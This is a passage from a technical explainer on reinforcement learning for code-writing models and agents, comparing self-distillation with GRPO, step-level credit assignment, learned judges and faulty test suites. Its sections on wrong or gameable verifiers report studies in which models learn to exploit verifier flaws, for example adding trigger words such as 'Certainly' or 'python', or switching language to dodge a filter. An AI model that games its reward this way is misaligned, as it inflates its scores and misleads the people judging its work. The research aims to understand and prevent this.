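SDPO did lead GRPO early in training for the two Qwen3 models, but the lead was temporary. After 80 updates, the length of the original comparison, Qwen3-8B scored 44.1 percent on the training problems with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO, using the new tests. GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 updates and finished with 46.2 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for SDPO.

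Each half of the benchmark has only about 65 problems, so the six-point gap for Qwen3-8B on new problems is about four problems. If the batches were as large as in the original experiment, the model practised each training problem roughly 100 times, which encourages memorisation. A larger training set might reduce the damage, but GRPO improved the models under these conditions.

A higher score on this benchmark doesn't prove that a model has learned from feedback. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on programs the models had generated, without running any tests, and scores on LiveCodeBench version 6 still rose substantially for six models.

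The failure to generalise matters much less when the aim is to solve one particular problem. A working program for that problem is enough, even if the model has learned nothing that transfers to other problems.

### Why a better-informed teacher can mislead

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the SDPO signal is biased. Averaged over enough attempts, GRPO's simple advantages point in the direction that raises the success probability, while SDPO's point towards the self-teacher's predictions. If the self-teacher misreads an error, more attempts will repeat the misreading instead of averaging it out.

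Adhinarta and colleagues measured this difference by estimating which change in the weights would most improve results on the held-out problems and comparing it with each method's update. On a scale from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction, GRPO scored +0.12 for Qwen3-8B and SDPO scored −0.17. SDPO also scored lower than GRPO for the other two models, though its scores there were slightly positive. SDPO's updates were far more consistent between runs, so its signal was less noisy, but it did not point towards better results on new problems.

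A self-teacher can also be better than the student on average and still give harmful advice. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved this with a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. It can happen with binary reward as well. Suppose a student usually solves `longest_run` with `groupby`, and its self-teacher has the loop version in view. To keep the calculation simple, treat the choice of program as a single decision:

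| Program | Student | Self-teacher | After a small SDPO step | After a small cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop (correct) | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| `groupby` (correct) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.455 |
| Counting (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.390 |
| **Success probability** | **0.60** | **0.70** | **0.571** | **0.610** |

The self-teacher succeeds more often than the student, yet the SDPO step lowers the success probability from 0.60 to 0.571. The step multiplies each program's probability by a power of the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the student's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The ratio for `groupby` is so low that this program loses a lot of probability, and some of it goes to the counting program. This is program aliasing again, because the method penalises a correct program for differing from the one in the prompt.

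The dip in this example is temporary. If the self-teacher were fixed and the student could copy it exactly, repeated steps would eventually reach 0.70. In SDPO, however, the self-teacher changes during training, and the student uses the same weights for many problems.

Agrawal and colleagues replace the loss with cross-entropy, −Σ q(a) log p(a), where q is the self-teacher's probability and p is the student's. A small step then moves the student part of the way in a straight line toward the self-teacher, as in the last column. They prove that this step raises the expected reward if the self-teacher does better than the student and the student can represent the change. The self-teacher had a success rate of zero at the start on 15 of the 19 hard problems above, so the guarantee wouldn't have applied then.

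Cross-entropy also gives rare tokens a stronger push. Suppose the only options are `0` and `1`, and the student gives the correct `1` on the fifth line a probability of 0.002 while the self-teacher gives it 0.8. The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. The average push on the logit of `1` is 0.002 under REINFORCE, about 0.015 under the SDPO loss and about 0.8 under cross-entropy.

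Another objection is that SDPO compares the two sets of probabilities at each position but doesn't trace later disagreement back to the choice that led there. In the counting program, the mistake begins with the decision to count characters. If the probabilities disagree only after `s.count` has appeared, the update may correct the token where they disagree without discouraging the opening that led to it. DistIL, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, addresses this by making a token less likely if the disagreement after it is large. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a similar correction to their own loss and found no measurable gain.

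In a rerun of the original LiveCodeBench experiment, DistIL scored 48.2 percent, SDPO 46.7 percent and GRPO 40.5 percent. This supports the original finding that models learn a fixed set of problems faster with self-distillation than with GRPO. But the rerun, like the original, evaluated models on the problems they were trained on, so it doesn't show whether DistIL avoids the losses on new problems.

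Self-distillation can also teach a model to be too confident. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a reasoning model mathematics problems with and without a full solution in the prompt. With the solution, its answers shrank from about 13,000 to 1,900 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 to 9 per answer. A student model trained to match this style stops checking its work, even though it won't have the solution when it answers. SDPO lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40 percent.

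In a more extreme case, *Rebellious Student* reports that a base model's score on mathematics fell to zero within 20 updates. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) consider this narrowing of the model's reasoning the main failure of self-distillation in mathematics. Hübotter and colleagues had presented shorter answers as an advantage, and in their chemistry tests the shorter answers were more accurate. They ran their coding experiments with the model's separate reasoning mode switched off, so their results don't show what happens to a coding model that reasons at length before it writes.

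### Changing what the self-teacher sees or predicts

Some later variants give the self-teacher different feedback. *WebVibe* (2026), which trains models to build interactive websites, shows the self-teacher a browser replay from around the first failed action. SD-Zero, a method covered in the survey *A Brief Overview* (2026), gives the self-teacher only the attempt and its binary reward.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to predict its mistakes. The model attempts a problem and separately writes down which pitfalls it expects, without seeing the attempt. The self-teacher then reads the finished attempt, a note on the error and the reference answer, and scores the tokens of that prediction. Training moves the prediction towards what the self-teacher scores as likely in hindsight. For `longest_run`, a useful prediction might be that separate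 runs of the same character need separate counts. The model doesn't have to write these predictions when people use it. Any benefit comes from changes to the weights it also uses to write programs.

The researchers added this objective to GRPO and to a form of self-distillation closely related to SDPO. They trained on LiveCodeBench problems in which programs read typed input, and tested on held-out problems that ask for a Python function:

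| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 55.8% |
| Self-distillation | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| GRPO | 55.4% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, with token weights from a self-teacher | 55.8% | 60.7% |
| Self-distillation and predicted pitfalls | 57.3% | 64.3% |
| GRPO and predicted pitfalls | 63.9% | 67.5% |

Self-distillation alone did worse than GRPO for both models and left the larger one below its starting score. This agrees with what Adhinarta and colleagues found on new problems. Using a self-teacher only to decide how much each token counts in GRPO made almost no difference to the smaller model and hurt the larger one.

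Adding predicted pitfalls to GRPO raised the score by 8.5 points for the smaller model but only 0.2 for the larger. The benefit may be greatest when successes are rare. In one setting with a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 98 percent of groups. Reinforcement learning alone ended with a success rate of zero, while adding the predictions raised it to 60.6 percent with the same number of attempts. But the self-teacher had access to reference answers, so the model was not learning from its failures alone.

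## What changes when one verdict covers a long piece of agent work?

Most of the methods so far train a model that writes one program and gets a verdict on it. A coding agent may read files, run commands and edit code a hundred times before it submits its work, and in the simplest form of training it gets a single reward of 0 or 1 for all of it.

### How an agent earns its reward

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an open training run in detail. Each task comes with a container, an isolated copy of a software project as it stood before a fix. The agent receives the issue and four tools, which let it run shell commands, search the code, view and edit files, and submit its work. At each turn the model writes some reasoning and a tool call. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the output to the text the model sees next.

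After the agent submits, the training software runs hidden tests on the changed repository. The reward is 1 if they all pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that such tests evaluate only the final state of the repository, not how the agent reached it.

Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that used RLOO's baseline and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in an attempt got the same advantage, and training skipped the tool outputs because the model didn't write them. In 200 updates without any demonstrations, a 32-billion-parameter model went from 23 to 42 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of 500 tasks.

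In a similar experiment, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised a 72-billion-parameter model from 11 to 39 percent on the same benchmark, while rejection sampling reached only 20 percent. An agent can therefore learn a good deal from a single verdict per attempt, but each verdict takes substantial resources to obtain.

### What one verdict costs

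*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,600 attempts logged during a training run. Attempts averaged 47 turns. The model spent about five and a half minutes generating text for each one, and the final tests took nine seconds. On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 200 turns, the paper's GRPO-trained agent averaged 114 turns and about 29,000 tokens per attempt. Even with a 50 percent chance of passing, when a verdict carries a full bit of information, the verdict provides about 0.00003 bits per token. The 500-token program with a 1 percent chance of passing got about five times as much per token.

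The run that Together AI describes used 64 H100 processors for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours. If that time covered 200 updates with 512 attempts each, an attempt took about 5.4 GPU-minutes. At p = 0.01, one success would then take nine GPU-hours on average. Each update also needed 512 containers at once. With other experiments running in parallel, the total reached thousands and crashed the software that managed the containers, so the developers had to spread them over many machines.

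Groups in which every attempt fails waste more computation when each attempt is long. On two other task collections, the same developers saw little improvement and often a high share of such groups. Difficulty may not be the only reason. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that many unsolved tasks have tests that reject correct patches.

### Running the code before the verdict

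Longer attempts also have an advantage, because the agent can test its work and fix mistakes before it submits. Suppose a model's first program is right 20 percent of the time, and the model repairs a quarter of its failures after reading the error. Its success probability rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The chance that all eight attempts in a group fail drops from 17 percent to less than 2 percent, although the reward is still pass-or-fail.

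Models don't necessarily use feedback about their errors well without training. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama 3.1 models on contest problems with up to three tries at each. After a failed try, the model received the failed public tests, with the expected and actual outputs or the error message. The conversation ended when a program passed the public tests or after the third try. The reward was 1 if the last program passed all the public and private tests and −1 if it didn't. Replies without valid code received a further penalty of 0.2. The private tests prevented the model from earning a reward of 1 by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

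The table shows the share of 165 test problems solved with a budget of three programs:

| Model | Three independent programs | Three tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

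Before training, the larger model did only slightly better with three tries and feedback than with three independent programs, and the smaller model did slightly worse. The models often resubmitted the same code despite feedback on its errors. After training, they made larger changes and fixed more mistakes.

Further runs show that the gain came from learning to use the feedback. When Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller model with three tries but no test results, it scored 10.9 percent. The trained models also repaired fewer of their mistakes when given error messages from unrelated programs at test time. Supervised training on 313,639 successful conversations didn't help either model on the test problems, where they scored 10.0 and 27.2 percent.

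The gain was smaller when the model was allowed more attempts. When the 70-billion-parameter model could write 100 programs and submit ten, training raised its score from 50.3 to 54.5 percent.

The method also gives different turns different advantages. A second network, called a value function, reads the conversation before each turn and predicts the total reward still to come. The turn's advantage is the actual total minus this prediction. If the model recovers from a position where the predicted reward was low, that turn gets a large positive advantage. The smaller model scored 16.0 percent with one prediction per turn and 13.7 percent with one per token.

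### Attempts that run out of time

Every training run has to limit the length of attempts, so it needs a rule for those that reach the limit. Together AI describes one called compact filtering, which leaves an attempt out of the update if it reaches the maximum number of tokens or steps, or runs for more than 20 minutes, even if the code passes the tests. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files until time runs out. Rewarding that attempt would reinforce the pointless edits along with the fix. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

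*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave unfinished attempts a reward of zero. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one passes, three fail and four run out of time. With zero reward and RLOO's baseline, each unfinished attempt gets an advantage of −0.14, so training discourages every step in it, including any that found the right file. This teaches the agent to finish within the limit, but may also discourage the long investigations that hard bugs need. Filtering out the unfinished attempts avoids discouraging their steps, but also removes the direct penalty for running out of time.

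### Credit for progress between steps

Cui and colleagues give each step its own credit by measuring how far the agent has got. Their measure, called a potential, combines two things. One is the share of relevant files that the agent has seen, where a file counts 0.2 if its name appears in search results and 1 if the agent reads it. The relevant files can be those that the reference patch changes. The other is the state of the hidden tests:

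test score = share of target tests fixed − 0.1 (if any other test broke) − 0.5 × share of other tests broken

potential = 0.05 × share of files seen + 0.2 × test score.

Each step's reward is the change in potential from one step to the next. Earlier steps also get a fraction of later changes, 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ for a change n steps later, because a good edit usually depends on the search that came before it. Training adds this credit to the ordinary RLOO advantage.

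Suppose an issue has one relevant file, one test that exposes the bug and 51 other tests:

| Step | Change in potential | Credit, with a share of later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Search lists the right file | +0.010 | +0.046 |
| Agent reads the file | +0.040 | +0.072 |
| Agent repeats the search | 0 | +0.036 |
| Edit fixes the bug but breaks two other tests | +0.176 | +0.180 |
| Second edit repairs those two tests | +0.024 | +0.024 |

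Breaking a test and then repairing it adds no net reward, because the changes cancel. An untouched repository starts at zero, whereas a plain pass-rate reward would score it at 98 percent. The credit is still imperfect, since the repeated search receives 0.036 only because it came before a good edit.

If the agent stopped after the first edit, its attempt would fail. In a group of 16 attempts where one passes, the verdict would give every step of the failed attempt −0.07, but the edit's own credit of 0.176 would still make the agent more likely to repeat that edit. This is useful if the edit needs only a small correction, but harmful if the approach cannot work. Partial credit for whole programs carries the same risk.

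Running the tests after every edit could make training much slower. Cui and colleagues avoid this by repeating the edits in a second copy of the repository and testing that copy while the agent continues. A test run took 7.3 seconds, but this method added only about two seconds to an attempt on average.

They compared this method with five others, starting from the same model:

| Source of the training signal | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per attempt on Verified |
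|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| Final verdict only (GRPO) | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| Verdict, plus rules about tool use | 57.9% | 34.1% | 107 |
| Verdict, plus comparison of steps taken from matching states | 58.4% | 34.7% | 94 |
| Verdict, plus each step's progress towards a successful state | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91 |
| Verdict, plus a rubric score from a language model | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117 |
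| Verdict, plus change in potential | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

The fairest way to measure the potential's effect is to remove it and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Without it, the method scored 59.4 percent on the first benchmark and 34.7 percent on the second, so the potential added 4.4 and 4.6 points. The test score contributed more than the file score. Comparing steps from matching states helped little, probably because two attempts rarely leave a large repository in the same state.

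These gains are for fairly small open models. Cui and colleagues list a score of 96.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### Trying a different action from the same point

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, estimate the value of a step by running an alternative. After an attempt ends, the method picks up to four steps at which the model was uncertain, with a preference for edits. It restores the repository to each of those points, has the model take a different action and lets it continue to the end. The step's advantage is then

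advantage = reward of the original attempt − reward of the alternative.

All other steps keep the usual advantage for the whole attempt. VinePPO uses the same idea, but with several restarts at every step.

A single comparison is noisy. If the original action leads to success 30 percent of the time and the alternative 20 percent, the advantage is +1 in 24 percent of cases, −1 in 14 percent and 0 in the rest. Like VinePPO, the method gives almost no signal on problems where nearly every attempt fails. The potential can still distinguish steps on those problems, as long as some attempts find the right files or fix some of the tests.

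The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model three times with each method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. After 24,000 attempts, the model scored 36.4 percent with GRPO and 41.7 percent with the alternatives. But the alternatives increased the compute used from 188 to 321 H100-hours. When the researchers ran GRPO for the same time on the same hardware, the model made 37,824 attempts but scored only 36.7 percent. This is strong evidence for step-level credit because the comparison accounts for all of the method's extra compute.

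A smaller experiment separated the benefit of better credit assignment from the benefit of finding better attempts. With 48 H100-hours for each method, GRPO reached 33.3 percent, training on the alternative whenever it beat the original reached 34.4 percent, and using the alternative only to score the original step reached 36.2 percent. The advantage depends on restoring a repository with little compute. When restoring and replaying took four times as much compute, the method scored 33.2 percent and GRPO scored 33.4 percent, in single runs.

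### Having the model rank its own failures

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each attempt one score but let that score differ between failed attempts. The model that made the attempts reads the reference patch and summaries of two failed attempts, then chooses the attempt that made more useful progress. The training software combines these choices into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15 for failed attempts, while a passing attempt earns 1.

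On SWE-bench Verified, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1 to 34.7 percent after 400 updates, and a 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4 to 35.5 percent after 270. Random rewards of the same size didn't produce these gains. The reported error ranges come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

### Rewards that don't need the tests to run

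Most projects on the code-sharing site GitHub don't come with a container in which their tests work. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided running code during training by comparing the model's patch with the one that the maintainers had merged. A badly formatted answer scored −1. Otherwise, a standard Python function scored the answer from 0 to 1 by how much text the two patches shared.

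With this reward they could draw on about 11 million pull requests. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model for 1,600 updates, with 16 answers to each of 32 problems per update. During training, the model received the complete contents of the relevant files and wrote its edits in one response, within a limit of about 16,000 tokens, rather than working as an agent.

The drawback is that program aliasing returns, since a correct patch can look very different from the merged one. Still, the trained model reached 41.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and improved on mathematics and other tasks outside its training. The benchmark score isn't comparable to the 42 percent in *DeepSWE*, which is for a single attempt. Wei and colleagues sampled 500 patches per problem and used tests written by the model to help choose one.

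A trained judge can accept solutions that look different from the reference. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to read a whole attempt and answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it solved the issue. The reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two answers. Because this reward is continuous, failed attempts in the same group can earn different rewards.

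Choosing a good judge was difficult. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used to provide the training reward, the first judge led to steady improvement, but the second made training unstable until it collapsed.

This is because picking a winner depends only on which attempt scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses every score. The second judge often gave failed attempts high scores and successful ones low scores. Its scores were also about three times as far from the true success rates as the first judge's. Shum and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well a judge separates passing from failing attempts overall, and whether attempts that score 0.9 succeed about 90 percent of the time.

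The SWE-bench Verified score was three points higher after training with their final judge than after training with test results. But a judge can make mistakes that a test run would not. One version ranked a random failing attempt above a random passing one about one time in five when tested on attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash. It had also learned to judge success from attempts labelled by tests, so errors in those tests could carry over into its judgments.

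## What happens when the tests are wrong or can be gamed?

Training treats the test suite's result as correct, but it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong program that passes. The counting version of `longest_run` is one if the suite lacks the string `"aabaa"`. A false negative is a correct program that fails. If the problem statement doesn't say what to return for an empty string and a hidden test requires −1, every program that returns 0 fails, even though 0 is a sensible choice.

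### How wrong verdicts change the update

Suppose the tests pass a correct program with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong program with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). If the model's success probability is p, then

expected reward = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + J × p, where J = TPR − FPR.

If the two rates stay fixed during training, the gradient of the expected reward is J∇p. If J is positive, the average REINFORCE update points in the right direction but is smaller than it should be. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about correctness. If J is negative, training makes the model worse.

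GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct program then exceeds that of a wrong one by J/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of attempts that earn a reward. Take tests that pass 90 percent of correct programs and 20 percent of wrong ones, so that J = 0.7:

| Success probability p | Attempts rewarded | Share of rewarded programs that are correct | Advantage gap, perfect tests | Advantage gap, faulty tests |
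|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 82% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 33% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 20.7% | 4% | 10.1 | 1.7 |

The same tests do far more damage on hard problems. At p = 0.5 the gap shrinks by 30 percent, but at p = 0.01 it shrinks by more than 80 percent, because false positives outnumber the rare successes that GRPO would otherwise weight heavily. The wrong verdicts also make training look healthier than it is. With perfect tests, 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts at p = 0.01 contain both rewarded and unrewarded programs. With these tests about 98 percent do, although still only 15 percent contain a correct program.

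Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 updates, with groups of eight, and flipped the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
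|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed at zero and lost nearly all its ability just below zero. The theory predicts that a model trained with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, only more slowly. These runs don't confirm this prediction, because the noisy versions were still behind when training ended.

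At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the gap explains this, because at the model's starting accuracy it gives 0.7 when all the errors are false positives and 1.6 when they are all false negatives. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, when nearly every program is correct, so false negatives may do less harm only while correct programs are rare.

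### Random errors and persistent errors

Random errors in test results can do little harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python problems of MBPP with pass-rate reward. In their main runs, they inverted all of a group's test results together, with a fixed probability. At noise rates up to 20 percent, the final score stayed within one point of the score from training with correct results. It was about two points lower at 30 percent and much lower at 40 percent and above. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs at each rate. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

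Inverting a whole group is also the mildest kind of error. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if 20 percent of groups are inverted, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its correct size. Errors in individual attempts change which attempts in a group look best. With 10 percent noise, Plesner and colleagues got a final score of 88.3 percent when they inverted whole groups, 86.3 percent when they inverted single attempts and 85.2 percent when they inverted single test results, compared with 88.4 percent without noise.

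In all these runs, the same wrong program could pass on one occasion and fail on the next, whereas a real test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time. Suppose a model writes a correct `longest_run` 10 percent of the time, the counting program 30 percent and the off-by-one program 60 percent, and the suite lacks `"aabaa"`. The tests then accept every correct program and a third of the wrong ones, so J is about 0.67. If the errors were random, the theory would predict that the model eventually succeeds on every attempt. But the correct program and the counting program always get the same reward, so training removes only the off-by-one program. If the other two keep the same ratio, success levels off at 25 percent while the reward reaches 100 percent. Success could end up even lower, because in the model of Rad and colleagues the most likely accepted type of program grows fastest and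 displaces the rest.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built persistent errors into a verifier (whatever decides the reward). They used sums of decimal numbers instead of programs so they could always check the true answer. With a correct verifier, two models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters improved from about 20 percent to 90 percent.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
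|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Persistent false negatives only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other repeated English words in a way that the language detector did not recognize as English. Both then got better at arithmetic. Models can do this only if the verifier accepts some correct answers.

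Persistent false positives were worse because the models learned to produce them. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100 percent within about 50 updates, so J fell to almost zero and learning stopped. A model that began with the trigger word "Certainly" went on to reason correctly, but one that wrote the other trigger word, "python", went on to produce code-like text with an invented output. Rewarding "python" therefore also rewarded a bad method.

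Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give attempts with a given feature. If a feature was common at the start, a negative value led to collapse and a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative value faded before they could do harm.

The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these results. In one comparison, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, which halved the range it accepted. It made fewer mistakes, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

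Using a perfect verifier for one update in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had levelled off, while the collapsing runs needed it for one in two. The models usually kept producing the trigger, so the faulty verifier rewarded every attempt and gave no signal, and the models learned only from the perfect verifier. The experiment can't show whether real test suites behave like these artificial errors, because that depends on which wrong programs the suites accept.

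### Tests that reject correct fixes

Repository tests are especially prone to false negatives because a developer usually writes them for a fix that already exists. People who build training datasets check the tests against the old code and the developer's fix, but rarely against a different correct fix.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 software-repair tasks, reject correct fixes. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue that the agent would see. If either model suspected that an assertion would reject correct fixes, a coding agent wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the developer's fix in the suspect detail. The researchers counted an error only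 if they ran the tests and the alternative patch failed.

Of the 2,001 tasks with judged assertions, 55 percent had a test that rejected a correct fix. In about half of these, the tests checked behaviour not requested in the issue. Other tests required an unstated function name, an exact piece of text or an arbitrary design choice.

The errors were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each of 512 tasks sampled for training eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74 percent had a test that rejects correct fixes and that the audit could not repair, compared with 20 percent of the tasks it solved sometimes. The contrast holds when counting only errors that both language models confirmed (68 against 13 percent) and when using labels that human annotators had made for another study (61 against 21 percent).

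For 184 tasks, the researchers were able to add the missing requirement to the issue without giving away the solution. The model then succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, the tests required a particular error message that the issue didn't give. Adding one sentence with the message raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

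### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful errors

Many developers drop the tasks that a model never solves. This filter would remove 40 percent of the flawed tasks in the training sample, but groups in which every attempt fails produce no update anyway. Across three GRPO runs, the never-solved flawed tasks made up 11.1 percent of all groups but only 0.9 percent of the groups with a signal. The filter keeps the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, which made up 19.5 percent of the groups with a signal.

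One of these tasks came from an issue in the pandas library that called for deprecating a way of passing data to a function, which means warning users that it will stop working in a later version. The issue didn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the real fix. All eight patches in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only the wording test. GRPO therefore raised the probability of that sentence and lowered the probability of four patches that may have been equally good. A model could produce the sentence by imitating pandas' usual style or by reproducing memorized code, and neither makes it better at repairing software.

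In another task, the issue was a request for one function to return results in pages, but the test also required this of a second function. Of 40 attempts, 30 fulfilled the request but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt also changed the second function.

To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues built several sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. In the filtered set, they replaced the never-solved tasks with ones that the model could sometimes solve. The table shows average first-attempt scores on held-out tasks over three runs:

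| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks improved scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on the original tasks. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two than any run on original tasks. The audited set's advantage didn't come from producing more updates, because 65.9 percent of its groups had a signal, compared with 70.8 percent for the filtered set, the largest share. The filtered set's result is less certain because one poor run lowered its average.

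The gain could come from fewer misleading rewards in the audited set, from hard tasks that a correct fix can solve, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one model and 80 updates. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the runs trained on original tasks peaked at around update 30 and then declined, while those trained on audited tasks kept their gains, so longer training might widen the difference.

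The audit's verdicts are also imperfect. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 suspect assertions without AI help. Both agreed that the issue did not specify the tested detail in all eight cases from tasks the model never solved, but in only 25 of 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. If the audit overcounts errors in the sometimes-solved tasks, the true contrast in difficulty is even larger, but fewer training signals were misleading. Counting only the errors that both language models confirmed lowers the share of misleading groups from 19.5 to 12.2 percent.

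In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a cheaper method, in which a language model judged whether each task's instructions were clear and matched its tests. Tasks that a model never solved were again more often faulty. Training on the tasks that passed this check improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

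### Tests that accept wrong programs

False positives were common in SWE-Gym as well. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests of audited tasks, 26 percent broke something that had worked before, and the researchers demonstrated each failure by running code. Another 37 percent were doubtful. Unlike false negatives, false positives were spread across tasks of every difficulty.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect training, with its main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. It trained the same model on 250 MBPP tasks in two setups that differed only in the tests used for reward. One setup used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each setup had five runs of 400 updates.

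On held-out tasks graded with the larger test suites, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the weaker tests. The statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and two others with 1 to 1.3 billion also stayed within the limit.

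Some wrong programs passed the weak tests and earned rewards. During training of the main model, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger suite. A program can also fail because a generated test is faulty, so Zhang reviewed all 2,821 under written rules and confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong. For the other two models, the figures were 45 and 63 percent. The rewards for wrong programs inflated the training score by about 8.4 points, with no measurable loss of ability.

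The models apparently didn't learn to exploit the gaps. The share of false positives stayed roughly constant during training, and the models already wrote the same wrong outputs before it. Egashira and colleagues instead saw the false-positive rate climb towards 100 percent. A model can learn a word such as "Certainly" once and use it on any problem, but a mistake that passes three tests on one MBPP task probably earns no reward on the next.

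A developer can also find weak spots in the tests with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted where false rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but didn't reliably predict where the model would end up worse.

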